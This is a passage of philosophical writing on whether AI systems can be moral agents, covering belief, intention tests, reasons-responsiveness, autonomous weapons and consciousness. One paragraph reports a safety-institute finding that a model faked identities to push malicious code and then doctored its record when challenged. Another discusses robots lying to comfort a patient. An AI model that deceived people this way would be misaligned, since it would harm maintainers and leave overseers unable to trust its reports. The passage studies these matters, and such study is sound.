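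On a representational theory, the system must build a picture of the world and use it to direct its behaviour. Gudmunsen takes the main version from Fred Dretske, who called beliefs "maps by which we steer". A wolf tracking an injured caribou combines what it sees, hears and smells into a representation of easy prey, and the chase depends on that representation. A robot that combines the log, a breathing monitor and Ruth's own words into an estimate of risk does something similar. A chatbot without sensors or tools has only the text that people give it, so it meets the condition only if reading about the world counts as gathering information from it.

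Teleosemantics is the theory least favourable to machines having beliefs. It holds that evolution determines what a state represents by giving it the function of indicating one thing rather than another. Machines did not evolve, though Gudmunsen notes that one could treat their design history as playing the role of evolution. Gudmunsen still thinks that if the theory is correct, artificial systems probably do not have beliefs.

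Some philosophers, including Coeckelbergh, would rather avoid this dispute. John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", for example, treats observable behaviour as sufficient evidence of moral standing. Gudmunsen answers them with a distinction drawn by Thomas Powers. A system has external intentionality if beliefs and desires can be used to explain its behaviour, and internal intentionality if it has an inner state that makes those explanations work. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, plainly has external intentionality, so people who doubt that he really believes anything must be doubting his internal intentionality.

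Gudmunsen argues that moral agency requires internal intentionality. Those who leave it out usually do so because we cannot look into other minds. This is a serious problem for consciousness, but on most theories beliefs depend on a system's structure, constitution or history, all of which we can investigate. Gudmunsen also warns that if scientists showed that internal intentional states occur only in biological brains, critics would say that only beings with such brains truly respond to moral reasons. Behaviourists would have no answer, because they had dismissed the topic of internal states. Functionalists could reply that machines can share the inner states that matter for agency.

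The warning gives behaviourists a motive for becoming functionalists, but it is not evidence that functionalism is true. The argument about evidence is stronger. Imagine a second robot that stores Ruth's likely requests and suitable replies in a long list, with no record of her last dose that it could use for anything else. On an ordinary night it might behave exactly like the first robot. An engineer could tell them apart by opening them up, and someone deciding which one to trust on an unusual night would want to know what the engineer found.

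### A definition of intention

Even if a system has beliefs and goals, we may not know which of them explains a particular act. Ward and colleagues, who are computer scientists, offer a way to find out. As a first approximation, they say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were also certain to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

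The full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation. An agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set Y for which

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed).

Here EU is expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the results to the agent, and π′ is another policy the agent could have followed. Fixing Y means making its outcomes the same as they would have been under π. The set must also be as small as possible, to exclude irrelevant side effects, and the outcomes are fixed only in the situations where this is needed.

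One of their examples is a program that recommends videos. Half its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. A user watches a video if it matches their preference or is addictive, and the program receives 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program shows everyone addictive videos when it could have shown everyone comedy.

| Policy | User prefers comedy | User prefers drama | Expected utility |
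|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive videos for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comedy for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Comedy for everyone, when drama fans are certain to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If drama fans were certain to watch anyway, showing comedy would be just as good, so the program chose addictive videos over comedy in order to make drama fans watch. By the same reasoning, it chose them over drama in order to make comedy fans watch. Suppose that addictive videos also keep people up late. If users were certain to stay up late whatever the program showed them, comedy would still score only 0.5, so the program does not intend to keep them up late. The definition does not distinguish manipulation from good service, because a program that gave all users what they preferred would also score 1 and have the same intention.

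Ward and colleagues use sets of outcomes because agents often have several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. Suppose each is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so that giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 2, which is still less than giving. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 4, so she would keep it. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She will also receive the charity's newsletter, but adding it to a pair makes no difference to the result, so she does not intend it.

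The definition also counts the means to an end as intended, which helps with Ruth's robot. Suppose the nurse replaces the tablets with harmless dummies and tells the robot. If the robot now opens the drawer, it was keeping the drawer shut to protect her. A robot that cares only about its manufacturer's rating would open the drawer too, because a dummy cannot cause an incident. To tell the two apart, the nurse can put the real tablets back and convince the robot that nothing will affect its rating tonight. The robot that cares only about the rating will then hand over a tablet, but the robot that has Ruth's safety as its final aim will not. If the robot keeps the drawer shut only because the stock list shows it as empty, neither change will make it open the drawer.

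Nobody can directly observe an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to earlier experiments on programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change course, so getting the coin was one of its intentions.

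They also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. A second result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have done more than make that outcome certain, either by telling GPT-4 what the instructions were for or by leading it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

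They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the version based on beliefs and utilities if the system responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems do not meet these conditions. The behavioural version is also easy to satisfy. Even a thermostat satisfies it, because it switches off the heating if the room is certain to be warm anyway. The behavioural version can therefore help identify a system's aims if we have other grounds for thinking that it has some, but satisfying it does not show that the system has beliefs.

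Even this limited help could be valuable. Fourie describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that was then unreleased. During a cybersecurity test, the model invented several identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. If the model had stopped inventing identities once approval was certain, that would have been evidence that it was inventing them to get the code approved.

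### Goals without beliefs

Some philosophers think that a system can be an agent without having beliefs. Their usual example is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison. The most widely used definition of this kind, according to Fourie, comes from Barandiaran and colleagues in 2009 and has three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must regulate its exchanges with the environment, as the bacterium does by swimming. And it must have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, so that some things are good or bad for it because they help or threaten its survival. Barandiaran and Almendros later applied these conditions to large language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

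Another thin notion, minimal agency, is more favourable to machines. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward, meet plausible conditions for it. He adds that those which use a model of their environment to compare the likely results of different actions may even act for reasons. The two CoinRun programs show how such a system can have a goal that we can discover by experiment, although neither has anything to lose in the way a bacterium does.

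In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes each system by a profile with several dimensions instead of drawing a single dividing line. The dimensions are how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. A bacterium might score well on goal-directedness and autonomy but not on planning or acting for reasons, while a chess program might plan very well but affect almost nothing beyond the board.

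Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even the basic agency of a bacterium. They argue that the goals of these systems come from programmers and training data, so their apparent pursuit of goals is an illusion. They add that language models rely on static data, do not learn from experience as it happens, and lack a body engaged with its surroundings. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, since they think basic agency does not require consciousness.

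The point about goals is hard to sustain as it stands, because evolution gave the bacterium its goal of survival; the bacterium did not choose it. Defenders of Barandiaran's conditions can reply that survival is still the bacterium's own concern, because a bacterium that fails at it ceases to exist, whereas a CoinRun program that misses the coin only gets a lower score. This difference is real, but it is not clear that acting for a reason depends on it, since a hunger striker acts for a reason that has nothing to do with staying alive.

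The point about learning applies better to a plain chatbot than to the systems that companies have since built around language models. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) describes agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and tools, work on complex tasks over long periods, and adjust their plans in response to feedback. A system can do this without any change to the underlying model. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that present systems have a sense of justice or a conception of the good, and they do not credit these systems with autonomy in a philosophically demanding sense. But one can accept this and still think that the systems pursue goals.

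### Companies as a precedent

People already attribute beliefs and goals to companies, which feel nothing. List (2021) compares groups with AI systems and regards them as two kinds of non-human, goal-directed agent. For List, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company's accounts and reports can serve as the first kind of state, and its targets and budgets as the second.

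List and his co-author Philip Pettit argue that talk of a company's beliefs is more than shorthand for the beliefs of its members, because a group's procedures can lead it to a view that most of its members reject. Suppose the three trustees of a care home must decide whether to hire a night nurse. They agree to hire one only if residents are in danger at night and the home can afford it.

| | Are residents in danger? | Can the home afford it? | Should it hire a nurse? |
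|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee B | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the rules require the trustees to vote on the first two questions and derive the decision from the results, the home will hire the nurse, although two of the three trustees think it should not. To predict what the home will do next, we need to know its own position as well as theirs.

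The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objects that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in the conscious minds of individual people, so a company has them only in an "as if" sense. List replies that social scientists could not explain how firms, courts and states behave without treating them as agents with goals, which he considers good evidence that they are such agents. His reply also applies to any machine whose behaviour we can explain only by treating it as an agent with goals.

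Companies, unlike machines, have people in them. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) does not think this difference matters for beliefs and desires, because a machine's memory and databases can play the same part as a company's policies and plans. He thinks it does matter for responsibility, because a company's choices draw on the free will of its members, whereas a machine's designers have already decided what it will want.

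Gudmunsen finds a further difference. A trade union might defend workers who are not members because its members think it would be wrong to protect only themselves. The union is sensitive to this moral reason because individual members were moved by it and argued for it at meetings. A union made up entirely of psychopaths could have the same constitution and voting rules but would not respond to the reason in the same way. So the precedent supports the claim that something without feelings of its own can have beliefs and goals, but gives much less support to the claim that something can respond to moral reasons when nobody inside it does.

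The analogy between companies and machines may fail even for beliefs, because companies have human members. A safety report in a company's files is about safety because employees wrote it and can read it. If all of a company's states get their meaning this way, we can learn nothing from them about a machine that has no people inside.

### Borrowed meaning

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to make a machine think. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to one another. His replies might convince people outside that he understood Chinese, though he would not understand a word. A computer also manipulates symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that any meaning they have exists "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He still accepted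 that machines can think, since he regarded the human brain as a machine that does.

Deborah Johnson (2006) drew the related conclusion that computers cannot be moral agents, because they have no mental states of their own and so cannot intend to act. She accepted that computer systems have a kind of intentionality, but said that it comes from the people who design and use them. *Machine Intentions* describes sceptics who apply the same thought to the Mars rovers. They think a rover's design determines its purpose so completely that whatever it does on Mars is an extension of its makers' agency.

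The CoinRun program is a problem for the view that a machine's goals belong to its makers. Its designers rewarded it for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. If it had a goal at all, the goal was not theirs. A sceptic can reply that "trying to reach the end" is only our description of what happened. But the sceptic is then claiming that the machine has no goals, which needs a separate argument.

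Interpretationists reject Searle's contrast between original and borrowed meaning. On their view, having a belief is just being open to a certain kind of explanation, so there is no further fact about which kind of meaning the belief has. Dennett adds that evolution designed us, so our own meanings are borrowed in much the same way as a machine's. Searle's supporters find this incredible, because they think each of us knows from experience that our thoughts are about things.

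Dretske's theory allows a less sweeping reply. Unlike a paper map of Ruth's flat, which is useless until someone reads it, a map in the robot's memory steers the robot past the furniture whether or not anyone looks at it. If the map is wrong, the robot bumps into a chair. Searle considered a robot of this kind and argued that even if some of the symbols reaching his room came from a camera, and some of those he sent out moved a mechanical arm, he would still be shuffling shapes without knowing what they meant. His critics answer that he is only one component of the robot, and that no single component of a brain understands Chinese either.

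If Dretske is right, whether a machine's meanings are borrowed depends on how it is connected to the world. A language model trained only on text can use the word "breathing" correctly, but its use of the word is connected to actual breathing only through the people who wrote the text. A robot that reads Ruth's oxygen monitor and keeps the drawer shut when the number falls also has its own connection to her breathing, through the monitor.

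## Recognising and responding to moral reasons

A robot that reads Ruth's oxygen monitor has its own connection to her breathing, but a smoke alarm has its own connection to smoke, and nobody thinks smoke alarms respond to moral reasons. The robot must also treat the falling oxygen reading as a reason against giving her a sleeping tablet. Gudmunsen describes the capacity to respond to moral reasons as the one condition of moral agency that everybody accepts. That is nearly true, but Floridi and Sanders's three tests for moral agency do not require it.

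### Noticing, weighing and changing course

Semler divides the capacity into three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation and see that they are morally relevant. It must treat those features as reasons, which means giving them weight for or against what it might do. And it must be able to change its decision when the reasons change.

In her example, Aleks can take a quick path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one that harms nobody. He notices what is morally relevant if the injury stands out to him as morally important. He treats it as a reason if he counts it against the quick path. To have the whole capacity, he must also be able to take the longer path because of the injury, and to take the quick one when nobody is in the way.

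An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. Semler describes a man who knows that causing pain is wrong but often fails to notice when someone is in pain, because he has trouble reading faces. Ruth's robot might instead detect the danger in her request but fail to act on it. It might label the request "dangerous" and store the label in a file that has no effect on its decisions. Or it might weigh the danger correctly, tell the nurse that a second tablet would be a mistake, and hand it over anyway.

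For Semler, it does not matter how an agent notices morally relevant facts. People can see that someone is in pain, but they can also read about a violation of rights and recognise it as one without feeling anything. A machine could rely on descriptions and measurements. Véliz objects that responding to a reason involves feeling moved by it. This objection belongs with the question of consciousness in the next section.

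Semler calls the ability to change one's decision "regulative control". In her example, someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently if she learns that one has stolen from the other. The term can mislead, because John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wrote the best-known account of reasons-responsiveness, use it for a genuine power to do otherwise. They think responsibility does not require that power.

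### How responsive must an agent be?

Nobody changes course every time they should, so an account of responsiveness has to specify how much is enough. Fischer and Ravizza addressed this in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). As *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains, they wanted an account of control that would hold even if determinism is true and nobody could ever have acted differently. For an agent to have this control, the mechanism that produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation, must be the agent's own (discussed in a later section) and must respond to reasons.

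To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we keep it the same and imagine situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently. The mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if the agent would recognise the reason and act on it in every such situation, and weakly reasons-responsive if the agent would do so in at least one. It is moderately reasons-responsive if the agent would recognise reasons, including some moral reasons, in a pattern that makes sense to others, and would act on a sufficient reason in at least one situation.

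Suppose Ruth normally asks for one tablet at nine o'clock and the robot opens the drawer. The table describes five nights on which the robot has sufficient reason to keep the drawer shut, and what it would do under each of four programs. "Warns" means the robot correctly explains the danger to Ruth and then opens the drawer anyway.

| What is different tonight | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
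|---|---|---|---|---|
| She took a tablet an hour ago | Refuses | Refuses | Opens | Opens |
| She has drunk half a bottle of wine | Refuses | Warns | Refuses | Opens |
| Her oxygen level is low | Refuses | Warns | Opens | Opens |
| She wants the tablet for her six-year-old grandson | Refuses | Warns | Opens | Opens |
| She is about to drive to her sister's house | Refuses | Warns | Opens | Opens |
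| Highest standard met | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None |

Five nights can only illustrate the standards. Program A would lose its rating if it failed on a sixth night, and Program D would meet the weak standard if on any night it recognised a sufficient reason and refused.

Fischer and Ravizza settled on the moderate standard. They thought the strong standard was too demanding, because a man who steals a book while knowing that he shouldn't is to blame even though he fails to meet it, having not acted on a reason he recognises. The weak standard also lets in behaviour that would seem deranged in a person. Program C meets it by refusing Ruth a tablet after wine, even though it might open the drawer if she had drunk whisky.

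The moderate standard requires an agent to recognise many reasons but to act on only one. Fischer and Ravizza defended this by arguing that a mechanism capable of reacting to one reason is capable of reacting to any. Alfred Mele replied with the case of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he will not go next door for his daughter's wedding, although he would leave the house if it caught fire. The fact that he would leave in a fire does not seem to show that he could have gone to the wedding. *An Analysis* also offers a counterexample to the moderate standard, and considers a reply based on work by Coates and Swenson, who treat responsiveness as a matter of degree.

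Their assumption is even less safe for machines. Suppose that under Program B a timer locks the drawer after each dose, and a separate component writes the warnings but has no control over the lock. The robot recognises all five dangers and acts on one, but it has no capacity to act on the other four. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the timer and the component that writes warnings are different mechanisms, so the refusal is not evidence about the component. That seems right, but it means we cannot tell whether the robot meets the moderate standard from its behaviour alone, without also knowing how its parts are connected.

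### Can a machine have judgement without a code?

Some philosophers think that no machine could have the right pattern of responses. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) presented two arguments against autonomous weapons, which would decide for themselves whom to attack. They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove.

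*Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets out the first argument in two premises: an autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, and moral judgement is not codifiable. The argument concludes that autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement. Purves and colleagues use "codifiable" to mean that universal rules could capture the true moral theory, and that someone with no moral education could apply those rules competently in any situation.

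There are good reasons to accept the premise that morality is not codifiable in this sense. John McDowell argued that however carefully we draw up a set of moral rules, there will be cases in which applying them mechanically strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy's particularism leaves even less room for rules, because he thinks that the same feature can count in favour of one action and against another. The fact that Ruth would enjoy something is usually a reason to arrange it, but not if it is her neighbour's humiliation. Even philosophers who believe in moral principles often say that applying them takes judgement. A nurse who follows a rule against harming patients must still judge whether a risky dose of painkiller harms someone who is dying in agony.

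The premise about machines is weaker. Purves and colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence who thought that what a computer does must be either arbitrary or strictly governed by rules. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that they overlook machine learning, in which programmers supply a method for finding patterns in sample cases and the machine derives its own principles. Simulating a human brain on a computer might be another way to avoid writing moral principles down.

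A machine can run on rules without anyone having reduced morality to rules. A learning system performs arithmetic on stored numbers, and an engineer could list every step, but the list would not be the kind of moral code that Purves and colleagues think impossible, because nobody without a moral education could learn from it how to treat people. If the human brain obeys physical laws, we could in principle list its steps too, and McDowell's argument does not imply that people with such brains lack moral judgement. Semler makes a related point, that codifiability is a problem about how people program machines, and that an agent without consciousness could deliberate much as we do.

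Uncodifiability still matters for systems that learn, because they must apply what they have learned to new cases. A robot trained on thousands of nurses' decisions could go wrong as the CoinRun program did when researchers moved the coin. If nurses had nearly always refused a second tablet late at night, the robot might learn to refuse because of the hour and then wrongly hand one over at breakfast. If morality is uncodifiable, nobody can write a complete checklist for testing the robot before it starts work either. These are reasons to expect errors in unusual cases, but they do not prove that a machine could never judge well.

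Purves and colleagues accepted that they might be mistaken, but said that if they were right, their claims would hold for every future machine. Semler (2025) thinks such claims go too far. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, she concludes that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, although she argues that existing language models and reinforcement learners are not responsive to moral reasons.

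### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a machine that always reached the right verdict. Such a machine would act in accordance with moral reasons, meaning that it would do what they support. To act for a moral reason, it would have to act because of that reason. Immanuel Kant illustrated the difference with a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the correct price only to protect his reputation. Similarly, a robot that cares only about its manufacturer's rating may refuse Ruth the tablet on all five nights in the table.

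Purves and colleagues argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons because it cannot act for reasons at all. On the standard theory, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire. Other theories require the agent to take something as a reason. T. M. Scanlon thinks this involves an attitude much like a belief about what counts in favour of acting, while Mark Schroeder thinks the reason must strike the agent as salient when it thinks about the action. Purves and colleagues think a machine can have none of these attitudes.

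This argument depends on the dispute about belief in the previous section. If functionalists are right, a machine could have beliefs, and probably Scanlon's attitude too. Semler describes an agent without consciousness that believes helping a stranger is morally right and wants to do what is right. She says that if this belief and desire lead it to help the stranger, it acts for a moral reason.

Purves and colleagues use two imagined soldiers to argue that if machines act for no reasons, this counts against using them. One is a sociopath who does not regard harm to other people as a reason against doing anything, but who obeys every order and every law of war. The other is a racist who enlists because he wants to kill members of a certain group, but who kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. Purves and colleagues conclude that a soldier's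 reasons matter as well as his conduct, a view with a long history in just war theory. If so, there is something wrong with sending a machine that acts for no reasons.

Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the opposing case with a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the situation, so that 20 per cent of his targets are morally inappropriate. A machine without moral judgement is faster and makes fewer factual mistakes, so only 5 per cent of its targets are inappropriate. The people the soldier wrongly attacked would have little reason to value his sound judgement.

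Purves and colleagues concede much of this. They claim only that there is a strong moral reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, and they allow that other reasons can outweigh it. Even this modest claim implies, oddly, that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine. The new mine would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, whereas an ordinary mine makes no choice. Purves and colleagues accept this implication but add that the new mine could still be better overall.

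It is hard to see why the new mine's ability to spare civilians would make it morally worse in any way, so something else seems to trouble us about the sociopath. We may fear what he would do if his orders changed, or think that he fails to care about people as he should. We could have the first worry about a machine too, but it concerns how the machine will behave. The second worry makes sense only for a being that we can expect to care.

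Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, offers a different objection. He imagines nations settling conflicts by sending only machines to fight in an area without civilians. He thinks that such a war would clearly be permissible and that any theory that condemns it must therefore be wrong. But Purves and colleagues need not condemn it, because they object to machines making decisions about human lives, and no human life is at stake in Madock's war.

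According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the chapter *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), by Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, starts from the claim that robots are not really moral agents. Moral prohibitions apply only to agents, so a robot cannot break one, any more than an avalanche can, though its actions can still have better or worse results. Talbot and his co-authors conclude that robots should bring about the best results, as consequentialism recommends, even if consequentialism is false as an account of what people ought to do.

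Suppose it is wrong for a nurse to lie to Ruth even when a lie would calm her and do no harm. On this view, a robot should lie to her, because no prohibition on lying applies to it. But the robot's builders are moral agents, and a company that programs it to deceive Ruth is arguably deceiving her itself. The chapter accepts that it can be wrong to build a robot that acts as robots should. It adds that when builders are uncertain which moral theory is true, they may be permitted, and sometimes obliged, to build robots that follow a theory they think is false.

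The argument assumes that robots are not bound by moral prohibitions, but this does not follow from their not being responsible for what they do. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. If an agent could be of the first kind without being of the second, a robot might do wrong without being to blame. Semler thinks that existing AI systems are neither kind of agent, but she draws a different practical lesson than Talbot and his co-authors do. In her view, it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to such systems even if their answers are reliable, because doing so replaces a moral action with mere behaviour.

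### Following someone else's verdict

Ruth's robot could call the nurse for every decision and do whatever she says. If the nurse is good at her job, the robot will usually do the right thing, but it is less clear that it is responding to moral reasons. Gudmunsen devised an extreme version of this arrangement, the "moral decision machine", partly as a counterexample to the codifiability argument.

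In a thought experiment set in the distant future, designers compile a database for a machine, recording moral decisions that people have made over hundreds of years and the detailed circumstances of each. When the machine faces a decision, it gathers the same kinds of facts, searches for a case that is identical in all relevant respects, and does exactly what the person did. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to moral reasons as adequately as people do, even though nobody has given it any moral principles. Moral reasons depend on the facts of the situation, and the machine matches those facts to a case in which somebody responded to the same reasons.

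Gudmunsen considers the objection that the machine would be inconsistent. During a hostage crisis, it might copy a cautious negotiator, find that the hostage-taker will not surrender, and then copy an aggressive one who storms the building. He thinks this would make it erratic but not incompetent, since most negotiators respond to much the same reasons. That may be too generous, because switching between two sensible plans is not always sensible. An assault might go badly because the cautious approach had given the hostage-taker time to prepare.

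Gudmunsen considers the objection that the machine uses other people's judgement. He replies that a person who uses a calculator still acts on her own reasons, and that the database is as much a part of the machine as a brain is part of a person.

A more serious difficulty is that the machine must find a case that is identical in the relevant respects. A nurse's refusal last year might match Ruth's situation in the medicine, the dose and the time of night. The machine can ignore a difference in the colour of the curtains, but not whether the earlier patient had a lung disease. Gudmunsen suggests that the designers could adjust the matching until most people agreed that it captured every morally relevant difference. If they do this by listing the facts that matter, they have to codify a large part of morality after all. If the machine learns which facts matter, it is identifying what is morally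 relevant itself, not just looking up other people's decisions.

The machine also seems to lack the second of Semler's three abilities. The danger to Ruth affects which case it finds, but the machine does not treat the danger as a reason not to open the drawer. It would copy a refusal even if the nurse in the database had refused out of laziness. It therefore responds to moral reasons only in a thinner sense than Semler's. Gudmunsen himself calls the machine "morally blind" and says it might be unable to identify the reasons it acts on.

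Gudmunsen also denies that the machine is a moral agent, but he does so because it relies on moral deference. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers think there is a problem with forming a moral belief this way, although they would not object to taking a pharmacist's word about a sleeping tablet.

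Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with Eleanor taking her moral belief from someone else. Hills thinks that Eleanor does not understand why eating meat is wrong, so she might not realise that the same goes for chicken. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen think the trouble is that her new belief does not express her own character or values. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa say it is hard to know whose moral judgement to trust. Gudmunsen argues that only the explanation about character and values counts against his machine. If that explanation is correct, the machine is not autonomous and so is not responsible for what it does.

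Gudmunsen suggests that many real systems may defer in the same way, including those that learn from supervisors' feedback and, less clearly, language models that learn from human writing. But learning from other people's verdicts is different from following them. Suppose the nurse tells the robot that a tablet is safe, although the robot's log shows that Ruth took one an hour ago. A robot that simply follows the nurse's verdict will open the drawer because she said so. That is often a good reason, but the danger to Ruth can affect the robot's decision only if the nurse has noticed it.

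A robot trained on nurses' past decisions has no nurse to tell it what to do when it is alone with Ruth at eleven o'clock. If it keeps the drawer shut when she has just taken a tablet or her oxygen is low, and opens it otherwise, its decision depends on the danger itself. Training explains how the robot came to respond to danger, as it does for a nurse.

Or perhaps the robot has learned to do whatever its supervisors would approve of. The danger would then matter to it only as a sign that they would want it to refuse. On most nights the two robots would behave the same way. To tell them apart, we could give the robot convincing evidence that its supervisors had misread the dosage chart and would approve a second tablet. If it had learned to seek their approval, it would open the drawer.

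## Moral understanding and whether it requires consciousness

A robot could refuse Ruth a second tablet because of the danger to her without understanding why endangering her would be wrong. Semler imagines someone who recognises moral reasons, weighs them properly and acts accordingly, but only by following a rulebook. She compares this person to the man in Searle's Chinese room. The rule-follower lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, not just knowledge that it is.

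A lack of moral understanding can show in what an agent does. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes a programmer who tries to stop a machine from making people suffer by telling it never to make anyone cry. The rule works until a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine will go wrong again in the next unforeseen case. Someone who understood why it is usually bad to make people cry could work out the exceptions for herself. Véliz and Semler agree that a moral agent needs this kind of understanding but disagree about whether a being that has never felt anything could have it.

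### The case for feeling

Véliz describes moral zombies as creatures that act exactly as human moral agents do but feel nothing. They give to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult strangers and betray friends, all without empathy, guilt or shame. She accepts that we can conceive of such creatures and that they could do great good and great harm. But causing great harm is not enough to make something a moral agent, since hurricanes cause it too. She concludes that the idea of zombies as moral agents is incoherent.

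In her view, they lack sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. This is a stronger condition than phenomenal consciousness, which a being could have even if nothing ever felt good or bad to it.

Véliz argues that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. Ruth's robot might store a list on which safety scores 0.9 and comfort scores 0.4. For Véliz, these are only numbered items, and the robot values neither. A moral reason, for an agent, has to be something that matters to it because it understands the moral significance. (Whether a machine could care about anything is a matter for the next section.)

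Véliz illustrates the point about understanding with a zombie standing on someone's foot. The person asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason it was given, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry a woman's shopping doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so her discomfort is only part of its instructions. People can draw on what Véliz calls an internal moral lab. When we think of injuring someone, we remember what pain is like and may flinch. She thinks even someone who gives to charity because of a philosophical argument needs a visceral sense of how bad extreme poverty would be.

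Véliz accepts that genes and culture program people in some ways, so her objection to machines is not that people program them. But dissatisfaction may lead a woman with a religious upbringing to change her life, and a machine has no such feeling to help it change its programming. Véliz also denies that there is any gap between explicit and full ethical agents on Moor's scale, because she thinks a machine that could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them would have to be sentient.

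In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness, based on its two usual conditions, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He divides the second condition into four abilities. An agent must have concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible". It must understand basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must recognize which facts make a principle relevant, such as someone pointing a loaded gun at another person's head. And it must apply the principles correctly in clear cases, for example by knowing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

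Himma acknowledges that these conditions do not mention consciousness, but he thinks each presupposes it. One of his reasons is that it would be irrational to praise or censure something that could not feel pride or shame. This may be a good reason not to treat a machine as we treat people, but it leaves open whether an unfeeling machine could have the four abilities.

Raffaele Rodogno gives a reason to think that it could not have even the first. According to Semler, he argues that nobody can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly without having mastered when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares the concept to that of red. A blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she could not grasp why some colours go with happiness and others with calm, because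 those connections depend on how the colours look. Rodogno thinks that, likewise, only those who feel moral emotions can grasp some aspects of morality. *The heart of an AI* similarly argues that current systems cannot develop a moral sense because they lack emotions such as sympathy.

### Concepts without feelings

Semler worked on these questions in a doctoral thesis supervised by Véliz and Hills. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, she imagines that engineers have asked a group of philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except consciousness. Semler goes through the capacities that moral agency requires and asks whether the robot would have to lack any of them.

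For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which can be demanding. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. For example, giving someone a dangerous tablet breaks a moral rule, whereas serving them porridge at suppertime breaks only a convention. Toddlers lack moral concepts, and Semler does not claim that existing AI systems have them.

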